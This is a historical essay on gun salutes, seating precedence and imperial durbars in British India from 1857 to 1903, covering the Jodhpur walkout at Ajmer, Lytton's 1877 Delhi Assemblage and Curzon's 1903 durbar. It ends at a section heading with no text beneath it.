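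Individual salutes continued to change. *Letter from Major Charles Kenneth Mackenzie Walter*, sent to the viceroy's private secretary in September 1876, reports on the Rajputana rulers. Walter was then temporarily in charge of the office Lawrence had held. The table below compares the salutes of nine rulers in August 1857 with those listed in the letter.

| State | Guns, August 1857 | Guns, September 1876 | Change |
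|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipur | 17 | 19 | Raised in 1869 for the ruler's lifetime |
| Jodhpur | 17 | 17 | Cut by two in 1870, then restored |
| Bundi | 17 | 17 | None |
| Bikaner | 17 | 17 | None |
| Bharatpur | 17 | 17 | None |
| Karauli | 15 | 17 | Raised by two |
| Kishangarh | 15 | 15 | None |
| Tonk | 15 | 11 | Raised to 17, then cut to 11 in 1867 |
| Banswara | 15 | 11 | Cut in 1869 |

### Guns and seats

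A prince's precedence, the order in which he entered a durbar, took his place and left, was formally separate from his gun salute. Walter noted that Kishangarh ranked above Bharatpur despite having two fewer guns. The ruler of Shahpura had no salute but had a seat at the viceroy's durbar of 1870.

Jaisalmer's ruler had a salute but no settled place among the other chiefs, because neither he nor his ancestors had ever attended a durbar. Walter put him thirteenth on his list, but added that such an ancient family would deserve a much higher seat if the ruler came. Walter apparently did not know of, or did not accept, an 1842 memorandum in which an earlier Agent, James Sutherland, had placed Jaisalmer seventh.

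Sutherland also differed from Walter in putting Jodhpur second, Jaipur third, and Bharatpur above Kishangarh. Walter listed Jaipur second but called it equal to Jodhpur. Officials justified precedence by lineage, which is supposed to be fixed, yet their rankings had changed within thirty-four years, so a prince who disliked his place could usually find a precedent for a better one.

### Raising and cutting a salute

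In March 1869 the government raised Jaipur's salute from 17 guns to 19, but only for the lifetime of the Maharaja, Ram Singh. He had held the Star of India since 1863.

In 1867 the government deposed the Nawab of Tonk for misconduct and cut the state's salute from 17 guns to 11. His successor inherited the lower salute, though he had not committed the offence. When the Prince of Wales visited Agra during his tour of 1875–76, the new Nawab received 17 guns for the occasion, but the government put off a general decision.

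In August 1869 the government punished Banswara by reducing its salute from 15 guns to 11 for a fixed term of six years. The term should have ended in August 1875, but Walter reported more than a year later that the restoration was "still deferred". Both states had regained their guns by 1947.

At 11 guns, the two rulers ranked level with a Political Agent on the 1857 scale and below the Agent to the Governor-General, whom they had previously outranked. The government also deposed the ruler of Tonk, but the ruler of Banswara kept his throne. A reduced salute on its own was a penalty between a private rebuke and an armed deposition like the one at Baroda in 1875. It required no troops or trial, and the government could reverse it at any time.

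The penalty worked only if princes minded it, and British observers had no doubt that they did. Mark Twain, who visited India in 1896, joked that a prince would remit taxes to get a knighthood and do "good work and a deal of it" for one more gun in his salute. The passage, which appears in *Indian Royalty* on Twain's Geography, is unreliable, since Twain thought that salutes rose one gun at a time and had not heard of any prince with more than 11. A ruler of Jodhpur provided much better evidence when he walked out of a viceroy's durbar.

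### The Ajmer durbar of 1870

Lord Mayo, the viceroy, summoned the rulers of Rajputana to Ajmer, a British-held town in the middle of the region, for a durbar on 22 October 1870. He wanted to propose a college for their sons and remind them of their duties to their subjects.

The invitation caused trouble in Udaipur, whose ruler, Maharana Shambhu Singh, headed the most senior Rajput house. His nobles thought a public durbar was beneath him. An earlier Maharana had met a governor-general in 1832, but in private, and the nobles maintained that the British had promised never to require such a meeting outside Udaipur again. Shambhu Singh decided to go, but asked for the same honours as in 1832. He also asked to be excused from presenting a nazr in person and from holding his formal interview in the public durbar.

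Colonel J. C. Brooke, the Agent to the Governor-General, answered that circumstances had changed since 1832 because the viceroy now acted for the Crown instead of the Company and was entitled to the honours due to a sovereign. But he promised that the arrangements would respect the Maharana's rank. In Lord Hastings's time the dispute had been over whether a governor-general owed the emperor a nazr. Now the princes owed one to the viceroy, and a prince who objected had to negotiate for an exemption.

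The officials arranged the morning by rank. The ruler of Shahpura arrived first, at half past seven, and the others followed at ten-minute intervals, with Udaipur last among those on the viceroy's right. Four officers, including the Agent and the Foreign Secretary, met the Maharana of Udaipur at the entrance to the tent, while an under-secretary and two aides-de-camp met most of the others. Udaipur and Jodhpur could each bring nine nobles, Shahpura two and the rest six. When everyone had sat down, Mayo came in to a salute and the national anthem, and they all stood until he sat down on a throne. The Foreign Secretary then introduced the rulers one by one. Every ruler except the Maharana offered a nazr.

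Takht Singh, the Maharaja of Jodhpur, saw that his seat was below those of the rulers of Udaipur and Jaipur, and he left the durbar and the neighbourhood of Ajmer in anger. Mayo cut his salute by two guns and withdrew the honour of having drums beaten for him while he was in Ajmer territory.

Takht Singh later visited the Maharana and gave a slightly different account of his grievance. He said he did not object to sitting beside the Maharana, but that it was beneath their rank to have officials sitting between them. The complaint had some basis, since the Foreign Secretary and his under-secretary had sat between the Maharana and the next ruler on that side. The explanation was also tactful, because Takht Singh had just appeared to dispute the Maharana's superior place.

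His objection to Jaipur was easier to understand. Sutherland had ranked Jodhpur above Jaipur in 1842, and for more than a decade the two had been equal at 17 guns. In 1869 the government gave Jaipur two more. Officials may have seen this as a compliment to one prince, but it also left Jodhpur behind. Only one prince could sit next to the viceroy, however many guns and knighthoods the government created.

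Takht Singh had been a knight of the Star of India since 1866, but the honour did not reconcile him to a lower seat, and he was prepared to insult the viceroy over the seating in front of the rulers of Udaipur, Jaipur and several other Rajputana states. He cared about rank either for its own sake or as a sign to other Rajput rulers of his house's standing, which is different from accepting it as compensation for lost power. Much of what he was defending was older than British rule, and he treated it as his by right.

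Takht Singh appealed to the secretary of state for India in London, who accepted his claim and restored his salute and privileges. Mayo had kept the quarrel from affecting other business. He sent for Takht Singh's two sons, who had stayed behind in Ajmer, and praised Jodhpur's administration of the district of Godwar.

The durbar also achieved its main purpose. Mayo told the rulers that if the British wanted weak princes, they would tell them to be "poor, and ignorant and disorderly". Mayo College opened at Ajmer in 1875 with 23 pupils.

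### Which favours the chiefs wanted most

By the summer of 1876 Lord Lytton, Mayo's successor but one, was planning a much larger gathering at Delhi to proclaim the Queen empress, and he needed to know what favours to hand out. Walter replied on 6 September in a memorandum marked secret and confidential. He wrote that the concessions "most acceptable" to the chiefs of Rajputana would undoubtedly be more guns in their salutes, followed by the Star of India and then a reduction in the tribute they paid to the government. He called the remark that "nothing touches the heart of a Chief so nearly as guns" undeniably true.

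This is an official's judgement, not a survey of the princes. It deserves some weight because Walter knew the individual rulers and was writing privately to colleagues who had a practical use for the answer. But he was responding to a memorandum in which Lytton had proposed raising salutes, and it was easy to agree with the viceroy. His order of preference was also convenient, because guns cost the government hardly anything, whereas tribute was revenue. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Walter hesitated to suggest anything expensive because of the government's "present financial difficulties".

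Lytton had asked only about personal concessions and acts of grace, so Walter compared one favour with another. He did not consider whether a chief would have preferred a larger gun salute or more freedom from the Agent.

Walter recommended salutes both to reward rulers and to correct inequalities between them. He wanted 19 guns for Bundi because its ruler was the oldest in Rajputana, governed well and gave "little trouble to the authorities". He wanted 19 for Jodhpur too, to put it on an equal footing with Jaipur and repair the inequality that the government had created in 1869. He thought that Bikaner, Karauli and Bharatpur had enough guns already, but suggested that the Maharaja of Bharatpur might have the Grand Cross of the Star of India, for which he had "long sighed". The order had no Grand Cross. The government had avoided that name for the sake of men like the Maharaja, though Walter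 used it twice.

Walter took the poorer states' finances into account. Karauli had repaid the principal of the 200,000 rupees it borrowed from the government in 1868–69, and he suggested waiving the interest it still owed, if the government could afford to. He proposed excusing Jaisalmer and Sirohi from the Delhi assembly, partly because Jaisalmer's income was very small and Sirohi was "very badly off". Even though ceremonial honours cost the British little, a ruler had to pay for the journey and the display when he went to collect them.

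Jaipur is the best case for comparing gun salutes with money, because its Maharaja had received every favour on Walter's list. He had the Star of India and a 19-gun salute, and in 1871 the government had cut his state's tribute from 800,000 rupees to 400,000. The saving was about a third of the yearly grant that the Company had fixed for the whole Mughal household after 1803. Walter found it difficult to think of anything else to offer him, "particularly" because of the tribute cut. He evidently weighed honours and money together, and thought the large cut made another honour less necessary.

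The memorandum does not show which of these Ram Singh valued most. The two extra guns in his salute would last only for his lifetime, while Walter mentioned no time limit on the lower tribute. Even if chiefs valued guns more than money, the government had still thought it worth giving up 400,000 rupees to a chief who already had the guns.

Also in 1876, the Native Coinage Act required the princely states to give up an older mark of sovereignty by closing their mints and letting Calcutta make their money. Mayo had written in 1871 that Indian coins ought to acknowledge British supremacy, as the Mughal emperors had insisted that coins acknowledge theirs. Princes had been competing for British honours for fifteen years, but Taylor reports that few complied with the Act.

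One of Walter's suggestions did involve effective power. The government had just ordered that the young Maharana of Udaipur, Shambhu Singh's successor, be given full control of his state. He had not yet been installed, and Walter proposed holding the ceremony at Delhi during Lytton's assembly. The most senior Rajput ruler would then have received authority over his own state from the viceroy, in front of the other princes.

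## The Imperial Assemblage of 1877

The title that Lytton proclaimed at Delhi came partly out of the Baroda affair. *The Royal Titles Act and India* (1968) records in a note that Northbrook, after deposing Malhar Rao in 1875, proposed a new title for the Queen to clarify Britain's position towards the states. His government wanted official language to call her sovereign of India, meaning paramount over the princes' territories as well as British India. The title was therefore a claim to authority over the princes before anyone thought of using it to please them.

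The Queen had her own reasons for wanting an imperial title. Taylor points out that her eldest daughter had married the heir to the German empire and her second son had married into the Russian imperial family. She would have liked to be Empress of Great Britain, Ireland and India, but Benjamin Disraeli, the prime minister, talked her into a more cautious title.

Disraeli's Royal Titles Bill met opposition as soon as he announced it in February 1876. Opponents found the word "empress" un-English and associated it with Bonapartist France or despotic Russia. A comic pamphlet against the title, *The Blot on the Queen's Head*, had a circulation of more than 100,000 by the end of the year. Disraeli got the Act through only after promising that the Queen would not use the title in the United Kingdom. India was therefore the one place where the government could make use of it, but Disraeli had hardly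 consulted anyone there.

### Lytton's letters of April and May 1876

Lytton was a forty-four-year-old diplomat and poet when Disraeli offered him the viceroyalty of India, and he admitted to an "absolute ignorance of all facts and questions" about the country. Many of his letters survive because his will asked for a full record of his time as viceroy. His daughter, Lady Betty Balfour, compiled that record in *The History of Lord Lytton's Indian Administration, 1876 to 1880* (1899). She wanted to defend him against his critics and to tell most of the story in his own words.

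Lytton reached Calcutta in mid-April 1876. On 30 April he wrote to Disraeli that nothing had struck him more about the rajas he had met than the importance they attached to their pedigrees. Many had given him printed family histories, some in English. These recorded small favours the British had granted, such as an additional gun in a salute, a return visit from the viceroy or a better place in durbar. Lytton thought the families prized these favours "quite as highly" as the land and revenue that an Akbar or an Aurangzeb had once given their ancestors.

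Lytton set out the political argument on 11 May, in a letter to Lord Salisbury, the secretary of state for India. Experienced officials, he wrote, were fundamentally mistaken to believe that Britain could hold India by governing it well, with fair courts, irrigation works and better conditions for the peasants. The peasantry was politically inert, and if it ever moved it would follow its own chiefs, however tyrannical, rather than its British benefactors. He dismissed the educated Indians who wrote for the newspapers as representing nothing but "the social anomaly of their own position".

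Lytton drew on the example of Austria, where he had served. He argued that the Austrians had governed their Italian provinces better than the rest of Italy was governed and had looked after the peasants, but had snubbed the nobles. The nobles conspired against them, and the peasants either stood by or joined in. Lytton concluded that Britain had to win over the Indian aristocracy by tying its interests to British power, without giving it more political power. "Fortunately for us," he added, Indian aristocrats were easily moved by sentiment and open to "symbols to which facts very inadequately correspond".

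Lytton explained more plainly than any other official of the period why honours could take the place of power in dealings with ruling princes. He knew that the honours would suggest more than the princes actually received, and he saw that as an advantage. But in the letter he was discussing power that Britain would not give, and he did not mention compensating the princes for power it had already taken. He wanted their allegiance because he feared Russia, which was advancing through Central Asia towards the Indian frontier. He was not trying to make them content for their own sake.

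Lytton had little evidence of what the princes wanted. He had been in India for about a fortnight when he wrote to Disraeli and less than a month when he wrote to Salisbury. Princes recorded small honours with pride in their family histories, but by 1876 the British had not granted provinces for a long time, so princes had had little else to record recently. The histories therefore could not show whether a prince would have preferred an honour to a province.

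Salisbury already thought titles could be useful. In 1866, during an earlier term at the India Office, he had considered the case of Azim Jah, who claimed to be the semi-independent Nawab of the Carnatic, in south-eastern India. If Azim Jah accepted the title "Prince of Arcot", he would become the Queen's subject and his claim would lose its basis. Salisbury called this "an ingenious escape from a serious difficulty" in a letter quoted in *The Royal Titles Act and India*. Azim Jah had already lost his state, and in his case the title was meant to replace a claim to power.

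### What London cut from the plan

Lytton also drew up his first practical proposals on 11 May, in the memorandum that Walter answered in September. He suggested raising the salutes of three rulers to 21 guns: the Maharaja of Kashmir, Scindia of Gwalior and Holkar of Indore.

His larger plans were more substantial than gun salutes. He wanted an Indian privy council of great chiefs to advise the viceroy from time to time on general matters of state. He also wanted an Indian peerage, with a heralds' college at Calcutta to manage its coats of arms and a *libro d'oro*, or golden book, listing the nobility, as in medieval Venice.

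Lytton's plan for a council went some way beyond symbols. It would not have given any prince a vote or a veto, but a ruler whom the viceroy regularly consulted on taxation or war might have had some influence over the empire's decisions. The council would also have brought together princes whom the treaties had kept from acting jointly on anything.

The authorities in London objected, and the peerage, the college and the golden book were dropped. Only a title, "Councillor of the Empress", remained of the privy council. Balfour describes the holders as the nucleus of a future council, and at Delhi Lytton announced that the Queen wished to seek the princes' "counsel and advice" from time to time.

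In August 1889 Charles Bradlaugh, a radical member of Parliament, asked what had become of the Counsellors Lytton had appointed. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir John Gorst, the under-secretary for India, replied that there had been twenty, twelve of them Europeans. He said that the title was honorary and that the holders had never met to do business because the government had never intended them to. He had no reason to think that viceroys had failed to consult them individually, but he gave no example. When Bradlaugh asked whether the eight Indian members were still alive, Gorst told him to give notice of the question.

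The princes did get more honours. Balfour lists pensions for old families, banners and medals for the chiefs, and titles for more than 200 other Indian gentlemen. The scanned text of her book also lists "increased salaries for life" for the principal chiefs, but "salaries" is probably a misprint for "salutes". Ruling princes drew no government salary, personal salutes lasted for life, and Taylor confirms that Lytton's plans included salutes of more guns.

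### Who came, and who paid

Lytton chose Delhi for its railways, its open ground and its history. He told the Queen that the ceremony would place her authority on the "ancient throne of the Moguls". The site was the high ground north-west of the city from which the British had besieged it in 1857. Lytton wanted to bring in Muslim princes, above all the Nizam of Hyderabad, who had failed to meet the Prince of Wales at Bombay in 1875. To do so, he proposed returning two confiscated Delhi mosques to their owners and helped pay for repairs to a third.

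He also dropped the word "durbar" and called the occasion an Imperial Assemblage. A durbar took place under cover, and no tent could have held the crowd. A durbar would also have meant lavish exchanges of presents and quarrels over precedence, which he hoped to avoid.

The sources disagree about how many princes came. In September 1876 Lytton told the Queen to expect 79 ruling chiefs, and Balfour gives 77 in her description of the plans. Frederick Roberts, the officer who laid out the camps, counted 63 in a memoir reproduced by Fordham University, and Taylor found the same number in the officials' report to London. The higher figures are probably for the princes who were expected, and the lower one for those who arrived. Lytton's own total of about 450 "princes and nobles" includes men who were not rulers. The 63 princes represented only about one state in nine, but those states included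 Hyderabad, Kashmir, Gwalior, Baroda and Indore.

The totals for the whole crowd also cover different groups. Balfour's figure of 68,000 covers people who had invitations and lived in the camps, while estimates of all visitors ran as high as 100,000. Delhi then had about 160,000 inhabitants.

In late autumn, news of a threatened famine in Bombay and Madras gave the critics a new argument, that the government was spending money on pageants while people starved. Lytton replied that the meeting was more important than ever. He said he would need the princes' loyalty if war with Russia came, and could use the meeting to settle with the governors of Madras and Bombay how to pay for relief if there was a famine. He held a long council on the famine at Delhi on 30 December. One result was that Sir Richard Temple was sent to Madras to stop what Lytton called an "alarming waste of money" on relief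 there.

Indian newspapers deplored the expense of the Assemblage, and the young poet Rabindranath Tagore wrote a song condemning the princes for clinging to a golden chair during the famine. Julie Codell, in *On the Delhi Coronation Durbars, 1877, 1903, 1911*, lists the famine and the government's callous response to it among the reasons for Lytton's later unpopularity. At Tanjore, in the Madras region, a local official used the money meant for celebrations to give poor widows a piece of white cloth each.

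Balfour complains that English newspapers enormously exaggerated the cost. She argues that the princes all came at their own expense, that most of the British troops were changing stations anyway, and that the viceroy paid for his own council's entertainment. Taylor contradicts her about the princes, noting that the government offered to pay the travel costs of minor ones. The government also housed newspaper editors free of charge, partly to improve their coverage.

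Lytton put the military cost at only £23,000, roughly a year's budget for such things, and expected extra railway traffic to cover the rest. Taylor finds his accounting dubious. At Taylor's rate of fifteen rupees to the pound, £23,000 was about 345,000 rupees, less than the tribute the government had given up from Jaipur alone each year since 1871. By the official figure, the Assemblage was a cheap way to buy loyalty, but that figure leaves out a good deal of the cost.

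In particular, it leaves out what the princes spent. Jodhpur brought almost 1,700 men, Jaipur 1,000 men and 300 horses, and Baroda 520 men and 10 elephants. Many rulers did not separate their own money from the state's, so when they attended at their "own expense", their subjects' taxes paid for it.

### In the viceroy's tent

Lytton arrived on 23 December and rode through Delhi on an elephant for three hours. From 26 December he received the ruling princes one at a time and handed out the honours in these private meetings.

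Roberts describes how Lytton received each prince. Mounted officers escorted the prince to the tent while the guns fired his salute. The foreign secretary presented him, and Lytton seated him on his right below a full-length portrait of the Queen. Highland soldiers carried in a satin banner showing the prince's arms under an imperial crown. Lytton led the prince up to it and told him it was a personal gift from the Queen, who hoped it would remind him of the union between her throne and his "loyal and princely house". He then hung a gold medal round the prince's neck and asked him to keep it as an heirloom.

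Besides complimenting the princes, Lytton assured each ruler that the paramount power wished to see his dynasty "strong, prosperous, and permanent". The princes had reason to want that assurance, since the British had deposed the ruler of Baroda less than two years earlier. Lytton was also reminding them that the British were paramount.

The ritual resembled a Mughal emperor's gift of a khilat, but Taylor thinks the whole design owed as much to Lytton's ideas of medieval Europe as to the Mughals. John Lockwood Kipling, the principal of the art school at Lahore, joined Lytton's staff to work on the banners. The banners had brass poles so heavy that it took two strong Highlanders to lift one, and the princes had to put them on elephants for the parade.

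Lytton told the Queen that he had arranged the order of visits on a new principle that removed all "heartburnings about precedence", and that every chief left his tent "radiant with pleasure and surprise". In March 1878, however, a member of Parliament asked about a story that Lytton had left Scindia standing outside for nearly an hour. Lord George Hamilton, the under-secretary for India, confirmed it from a private source in an answer recorded in Hansard. Scindia was unwell that day, and though he was perfectly courteous, his manner showed some annoyance. The next day it was Scindia who offered an explanation, which Lytton accepted.

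Hyderabad's visit went worse. The Nizam was still a boy, and his minister, Sir Salar Jung, translated for him. Lytton spoke of "loyalty" and "allegiance", and Salar Jung turned these into "friendship" and "alliance". According to Taylor, Lytton rebuked the minister, then had the government's own translator tell the Nizam that the viceroy had meant "obedience" and "fidelity".

Both men had a serious point, because an ally could accept a banner and a medal from an equal as courtesies, but accepting them from a superior marked him as being in that superior's service. Shah Alam and Wellesley had disagreed over the same question, but the sides had since switched, and the British now insisted that the gift made the recipient a subordinate.

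### New Year's Day

The public ceremony on 1 January 1877 took place on an open plain about three miles from the main camp. Lytton's throne stood in a six-sided pavilion in the middle. A curved stand some 800 feet long, for the ruling chiefs and high officials, faced the pavilion, and two more stands behind it held spectators.

Each chief sat in front of his own banner, and the organisers mixed the princes with the British officials so that nobody could work out an order of rank. This was sensible after the Ajmer durbar, where the Maharaja of Jodhpur had walked out in a dispute over a chair. It also meant that the largest gathering of princes the British had ever held did not settle their order of precedence.

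Lytton entered at noon in the robes of the Star of India. According to the report reprinted in The Victorian Web's *The Imperial Assembly at Delhi*, Major Barnes, the chief herald, read the proclamation in English, and the foreign secretary read it in Urdu. The Urdu title was Kaisar-i-Hind, "Caesar of India". The government had rejected *malika*, the usual word for queen, because it commonly meant a prince's wife. Salisbury accepted the masculine Kaisar because he did not want to change the coins when a king succeeded.

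The artillery fired 101 salvos and the infantry fired along its whole line, which made the elephants bolt through the crowd. In the speech that followed, Lytton praised the princes for their loyalty, but told Indians who hoped for a share in governing British India that the top of the administration had to remain English. Taylor doubts that many people heard him, because the stands were at least a hundred metres away.

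The ceremony ended with an unplanned series of congratulations from several princes. The first to rise was Scindia, whom Lytton had kept waiting a few days earlier. In Balfour's account, Scindia addressed the Queen as "Shah-in-Shah Padshah", monarch of monarchs, and prayed that her power would "remain steadfast for ever". Padshah was the Mughal emperor's title, which the ruler of Awadh had taken in 1819.

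Lytton was delighted. He explained to the Queen that the princes had always avoided this word because it implied a right to give absolute orders. He wrote that Scindia's use of it, as spokesman for them all, fixed her supremacy "beyond all possibility of future question".

Scindia's one sentence of congratulation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Neither Balfour nor Roberts records that the other princes had chosen him to speak for them, and a flattering form of address does not have the force of a treaty. He also had reason to be gracious, since the Queen made him and the Maharaja of Kashmir honorary generals in the British army on the same day, as The London Gazette announced.

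The other speeches were more guarded. Salar Jung, speaking for the Nizam, conveyed congratulations and prayers for the empire. The rulers of Udaipur and Jaipur asked Lytton to send the Queen a telegram. The Maharaja of Kashmir came closest to Lytton's hopes, saying he would now consider himself secure under the Queen's protection.

Taylor sees less submission in the Assemblage than historians often have. At Ajmer in 1870, every ruler but one had publicly offered the viceroy a nazr. At Delhi they offered none on the day itself and pledged loyalty in private. He thinks the princes gained more from the Assemblage than anyone else, because they went home with their authority and rank confirmed. This is persuasive for most of them, but less so for the few at the very top, who held a rank that the government was then taking away.

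### Twenty-one guns and thirty-one

Before the Assemblage the viceroy received a salute of 21 guns. According to Balfour, the Nizam of Hyderabad and the Gaekwar of Baroda received the same salute, and she writes that nothing could be more significant to Indian minds. Some princes also had treaties, nearly a century old, that could be read as making them the viceroy's equals in dignity. In 1877 the government raised the viceroy's salute to 31 guns.

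The Nizam kept his 21-gun salute, which was higher than almost any other prince's, but the viceroy's rose from 21 guns to 31, leaving the Nizam ten behind. Even a ruler whom Lytton promoted from 19 guns to 21 fell further behind the viceroy, from two guns short to ten.

On 20 January 1877 the Spectator repeated a story that the Times had received from Delhi. Great chiefs who had been given 21-gun salutes as a special favour complained that they had not been honoured at all, because their rank relative to the viceroy's was lower than before. They had always maintained that they were his equals outside their own territories and his superiors inside them. They had gone home "very grumpily". The magazine compared them to men who had been offered dukedoms and wanted to be royal dukes.

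Lytton's letter to the Queen, finished ten days earlier, describes the princes as cordial and grateful. Neither account is ideal, since The Spectator had the story at second hand and called it a "very curious statement", while Lytton was reporting to his sovereign on the success of his own idea. Both may be partly right, because a prince could enjoy receiving his medal in the tent and still resent the gun salutes after hearing the viceroy's.

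It is hard to say who was complaining. The Nizam and the Gaekwar were children, so the complaints presumably came from ministers such as Salar Jung or from adult rulers with new salutes. The sources also disagree about who already had 21 guns. Codell, in her article on The Victorian Web, writes that Lytton raised Hyderabad, Baroda and Mysore to that number for the Assemblage, whereas Balfour writes that Hyderabad and Baroda already had as many guns as the viceroy. If Codell is right, the rulers of Hyderabad and Baroda gained two or more guns but fell further behind the viceroy.

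Balfour, who was on Lytton's side, provides the best support for the princes' complaint. She agrees that after the Delhi assemblage a 21-gun salute "ceased" to be a sign of equality with the sovereign's representative, and she counts this among the event's benefits. She explains that before 1877 some chiefs had acted as if they were independent powers when it seemed safe.

This counts against reading the Assemblage simply as compensation. The government took from the greatest princes one of the few marks of equality they still had, in the same fortnight as it handed out banners, medals and salute guns. The change also showed that the government could reduce the value of a salute without changing the number of guns.

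### The Khan of Kalat's banner

One story in Lytton's letter to the Queen fits his theory almost too well. The Khan of Kalat, who ruled a territory in Baluchistan, beyond India's western frontier, came to Delhi with his chiefs and asked for a banner like the other rulers'. Officials explained that banners were only for the Queen's feudatories, and that he could not take one without compromising his independence. By Lytton's account, the Khan answered that he was as loyal a feudatory as any and added, "I don't want to be an independent prince."

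Taken at face value, Lytton's account shows the Khan offering to give up his independence for an embroidered satin banner. It is the most striking evidence from 1877 that ceremonial standing could matter more to a prince than power. But Lytton is the only source, and he had predicted that princes would behave like this and was writing to please the Queen. His daughter then chose the account for a book defending him. Lytton does not say who interpreted for the Khan or whether the Khan ever received the banner.

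Even if the conversation took place as Lytton told it, the Khan was giving up less than it seems. Less than a year before, he and his chiefs had been at war. Earlier in December he had signed a treaty with Lytton at Jacobabad, and a British officer was to live at his court, with an agent at Quetta. Lytton wrote that the British could not properly support the Khan unless they occupied Quetta. He also described the Khan trembling as he was led to his seat at Jacobabad, and compared the Khan's face to that of a hunted animal.

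In that position, the Khan might sensibly have wanted to be counted as the Queen's vassal, because a vassal could expect protection. Because he was independent, he had been seated at the Assemblage in the spectators' stand among the foreign envoys, while the feudatories sat opposite the throne beneath their banners. He may well have cared about the banner for itself, but he could also see that all the rulers with British guarantees had one.

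Lytton told a similar story about the Maharaja of Kashmir. Months earlier, when they discussed posting a British officer at Gilgit, on Kashmir's northern frontier, the Maharaja had kept his councillors around him and suspected a hidden meaning in every word. The day after the proclamation, he sent them out of the room and said, "Give me your orders and they shall be obeyed." His manner may really have changed, but he had agreed to the officer at Gilgit before he received any of the honours, so they cannot have brought about that concession.

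Holkar of Indore, another grateful prince, told Lytton that India had been a heap of stones and was now a house with every stone in its right place. He also gave £800 towards famine relief. According to Balfour's summary of Lytton's letter, Holkar was grateful because the government had promised to correct the boundary of Khandesh, a British district next to his state, in his favour.

Hyderabad also wanted land, and its minister, Salar Jung, used the visit to press for the return of Berar, which Dalhousie had taken from the Nizam. Lytton provided the Nizam with a banner and a house newly repaired for the occasion, but he refused to discuss Berar and reprimanded Salar Jung for raising it.

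## The Delhi durbars of 1903 and 1911

At Lytton's Assemblage of 1877, most of the princes sat and listened. The British held two more great assemblies on the same ground outside Delhi and gave the princes an active part in both. In 1903 the princes joined the viceroy's procession and climbed a dais to congratulate the new King-Emperor in his absence. In 1911 they bowed to his successor in person. Their part in the ceremonies also allowed princes to spoil them, and two of the most senior did. The Maharana of Udaipur travelled to Delhi in 1903 but missed the durbar. In 1911 the ruler of Baroda turned his back on the King in front of up to 100,000 people and several film cameras.

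### Curzon and the princes

Keen treats Lord Curzon's term as viceroy, from 1899 to 1905, as the exception to the government's usual reluctance to interfere with adult rulers. Curzon saw the princes as pillars of the state, according to Codell, and was determined that they should not see themselves as kings.

In April 1902 Curzon told Lord George Hamilton, the secretary of state for India, that he was waging "quiet, but unceasing warfare" on princes who called their children the royal family, wrote of their own "reign" or "throne", put a royal crown on their writing paper or dressed their servants in royal scarlet. He also complained that London undid his work. In August he wrote that officials in India knew each ruler's real merits, but that in England any Indian with a turban and enough jewels passed for "a miniature Akbar".

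Curzon therefore had reasons to want princes to stay at home. Sayajirao, the Gaekwar of Baroda, whom the British had installed as a boy in place of Malhar Rao in 1875, travelled often. When he left for Europe in 1900, Curzon issued a circular requiring all rulers to seek permission for future trips. Pillai, in *How Maharajah Sayaji Rao of Baroda temporarily defied the British government*, an extract from *False Allies*, writes that people generally took the circular as a rebuke to Baroda. Sayajirao considered protesting, but his advisers talked him out of it.

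Curzon now required all princes, who taxed their own subjects and ran their own courts, to get the viceroy's permission to travel abroad. The government had already used this control on Sayajirao. *Princely Anticolonialism from India to "Free America"* (Segura-Garcia, 2024) records that in 1894 it refused to let him visit the United States or anywhere else, and that he could not leave India again for six years. Officials feared that a ruler who was always abroad would lose touch with his subjects and be of no use in governing them. They also disliked the Indian exiles he might meet. *From illiterate boy to modern maharaja*, an article in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, adds that officials usually worried about princes in Europe having sex with white women, but that in Sayajirao's case they worried about politics.

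### A part in the ceremony, 1903

Edward VII came to the throne in 1901, and on 19 March 1902 Curzon wrote to each chief, addressing him as "My Esteemed Friend", to invite him to a durbar in the new King's honour. He told them that the King would regard their presence as equivalent to attending the coronation in England. Howard Vincent, a Conservative member of Parliament, described the arrangements in a short book, *Russia and India in 1903* (1903), preserved in the Qatar Digital Library.

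A ruler's gun salute determined the guard of honour that met him at the station, the guard on his camp, the escort that went out with him and the number of followers he could bring. A prince with a 21-gun salute could bring 500, not counting servants, and the limit fell by stages to 100 for chiefs with no salute. Vincent noticed that everyone attached to a prince's court pressed to be taken along, and that the princes invariably exceeded their limits.

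In August 1902 Curzon informed the chiefs that he would not exchange formal visits with them, a courtesy that princely families had proudly recorded. Someone evidently suggested that this had hurt the princes' feelings, which Vincent flatly denied. He said no other arrangement was possible because the camps covered nearly 100 square miles. Even if he was right about the distances, the princes could still have been hurt.

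In other ways Curzon gave the princes much more to do than Lytton had. Codell counts 100 chiefs at the durbar, up from 63 in 1877. Curzon included them in his procession through Delhi, which Lytton had not done. He also sat among them in the amphitheatre. According to the official history, which Codell quotes, this was meant to make them feel they had come as "trusted supporters" of the government, and not to pay "a reluctant homage to alien rulers" as in 1877.

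During the ceremony on 1 January 1903, each prince mounted the dais and gave a message of congratulation to the King-Emperor. He offered no nazr, and Curzon shook his hand. Keen quotes Curzon's claim that an exchange of "homage and courtesy" had been "an immemorial feature" of accession durbars in India, but the handshake was plainly a British addition. It was kinder to a prince's pride than a nazr, since Englishmen shook hands with their equals, though the prince still had to walk up to the viceroy.

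Hamilton was uneasy when he read the reports. He wrote to Curzon on 23 January that the princes had been the performers and the British officials nowhere, and asked whether this would give the princes an exaggerated idea of their importance and make them harder to manage. Curzon had already told him that the princes went home proud of their position as "partners and pillars of the Empire". The two words suggest rather different positions, because a partner expects to be consulted. A few months later Curzon went further, writing that history had at last moulded the "scattered and often warring atoms" of India into a single whole (quoted in Sundaram, 2012, *Looking Back at a Visual Archive*).

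These are the organiser's opinions of his own event, and at least one of the partners had tried hard not to come. Sayajirao thought the procession of princes demeaning, and Pillai agrees that it was really a homage to Curzon. Sayajirao wrote that joining it would "seriously inconvenience" him, but Curzon insisted, and Sayajirao gave in while stating that the visit was "forced upon him". Then an elderly widow died in his palace, which gave him an excuse to arrive several days late. The Lafayette Studio, an archive of portrait photographs with biographical notes, lists him as attending all three Delhi assemblies and receiving gold durbar medals.

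The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, had meanwhile moved its annual meeting forward to December 1902 so that its exhibition at Ahmedabad would open before Curzon's display of Indian crafts at Delhi. Codell reports that Sayajirao spoke there "in the simplest of simple dress", although British rules required princes to wear their finery on state occasions. Much of the Indian press praised him and attacked the viceroy. Some papers called the Delhi durbar the "Curzonation Durbar", and the *Hindoo Patriot* called it "an extravagant waste". The economist R. C. Dutt, later Sayajirao's chief minister, said it was odd to hold an expensive durbar while tens of thousands of people in the country were still in famine relief camps.

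### The Maharana of Udaipur stays in his camp

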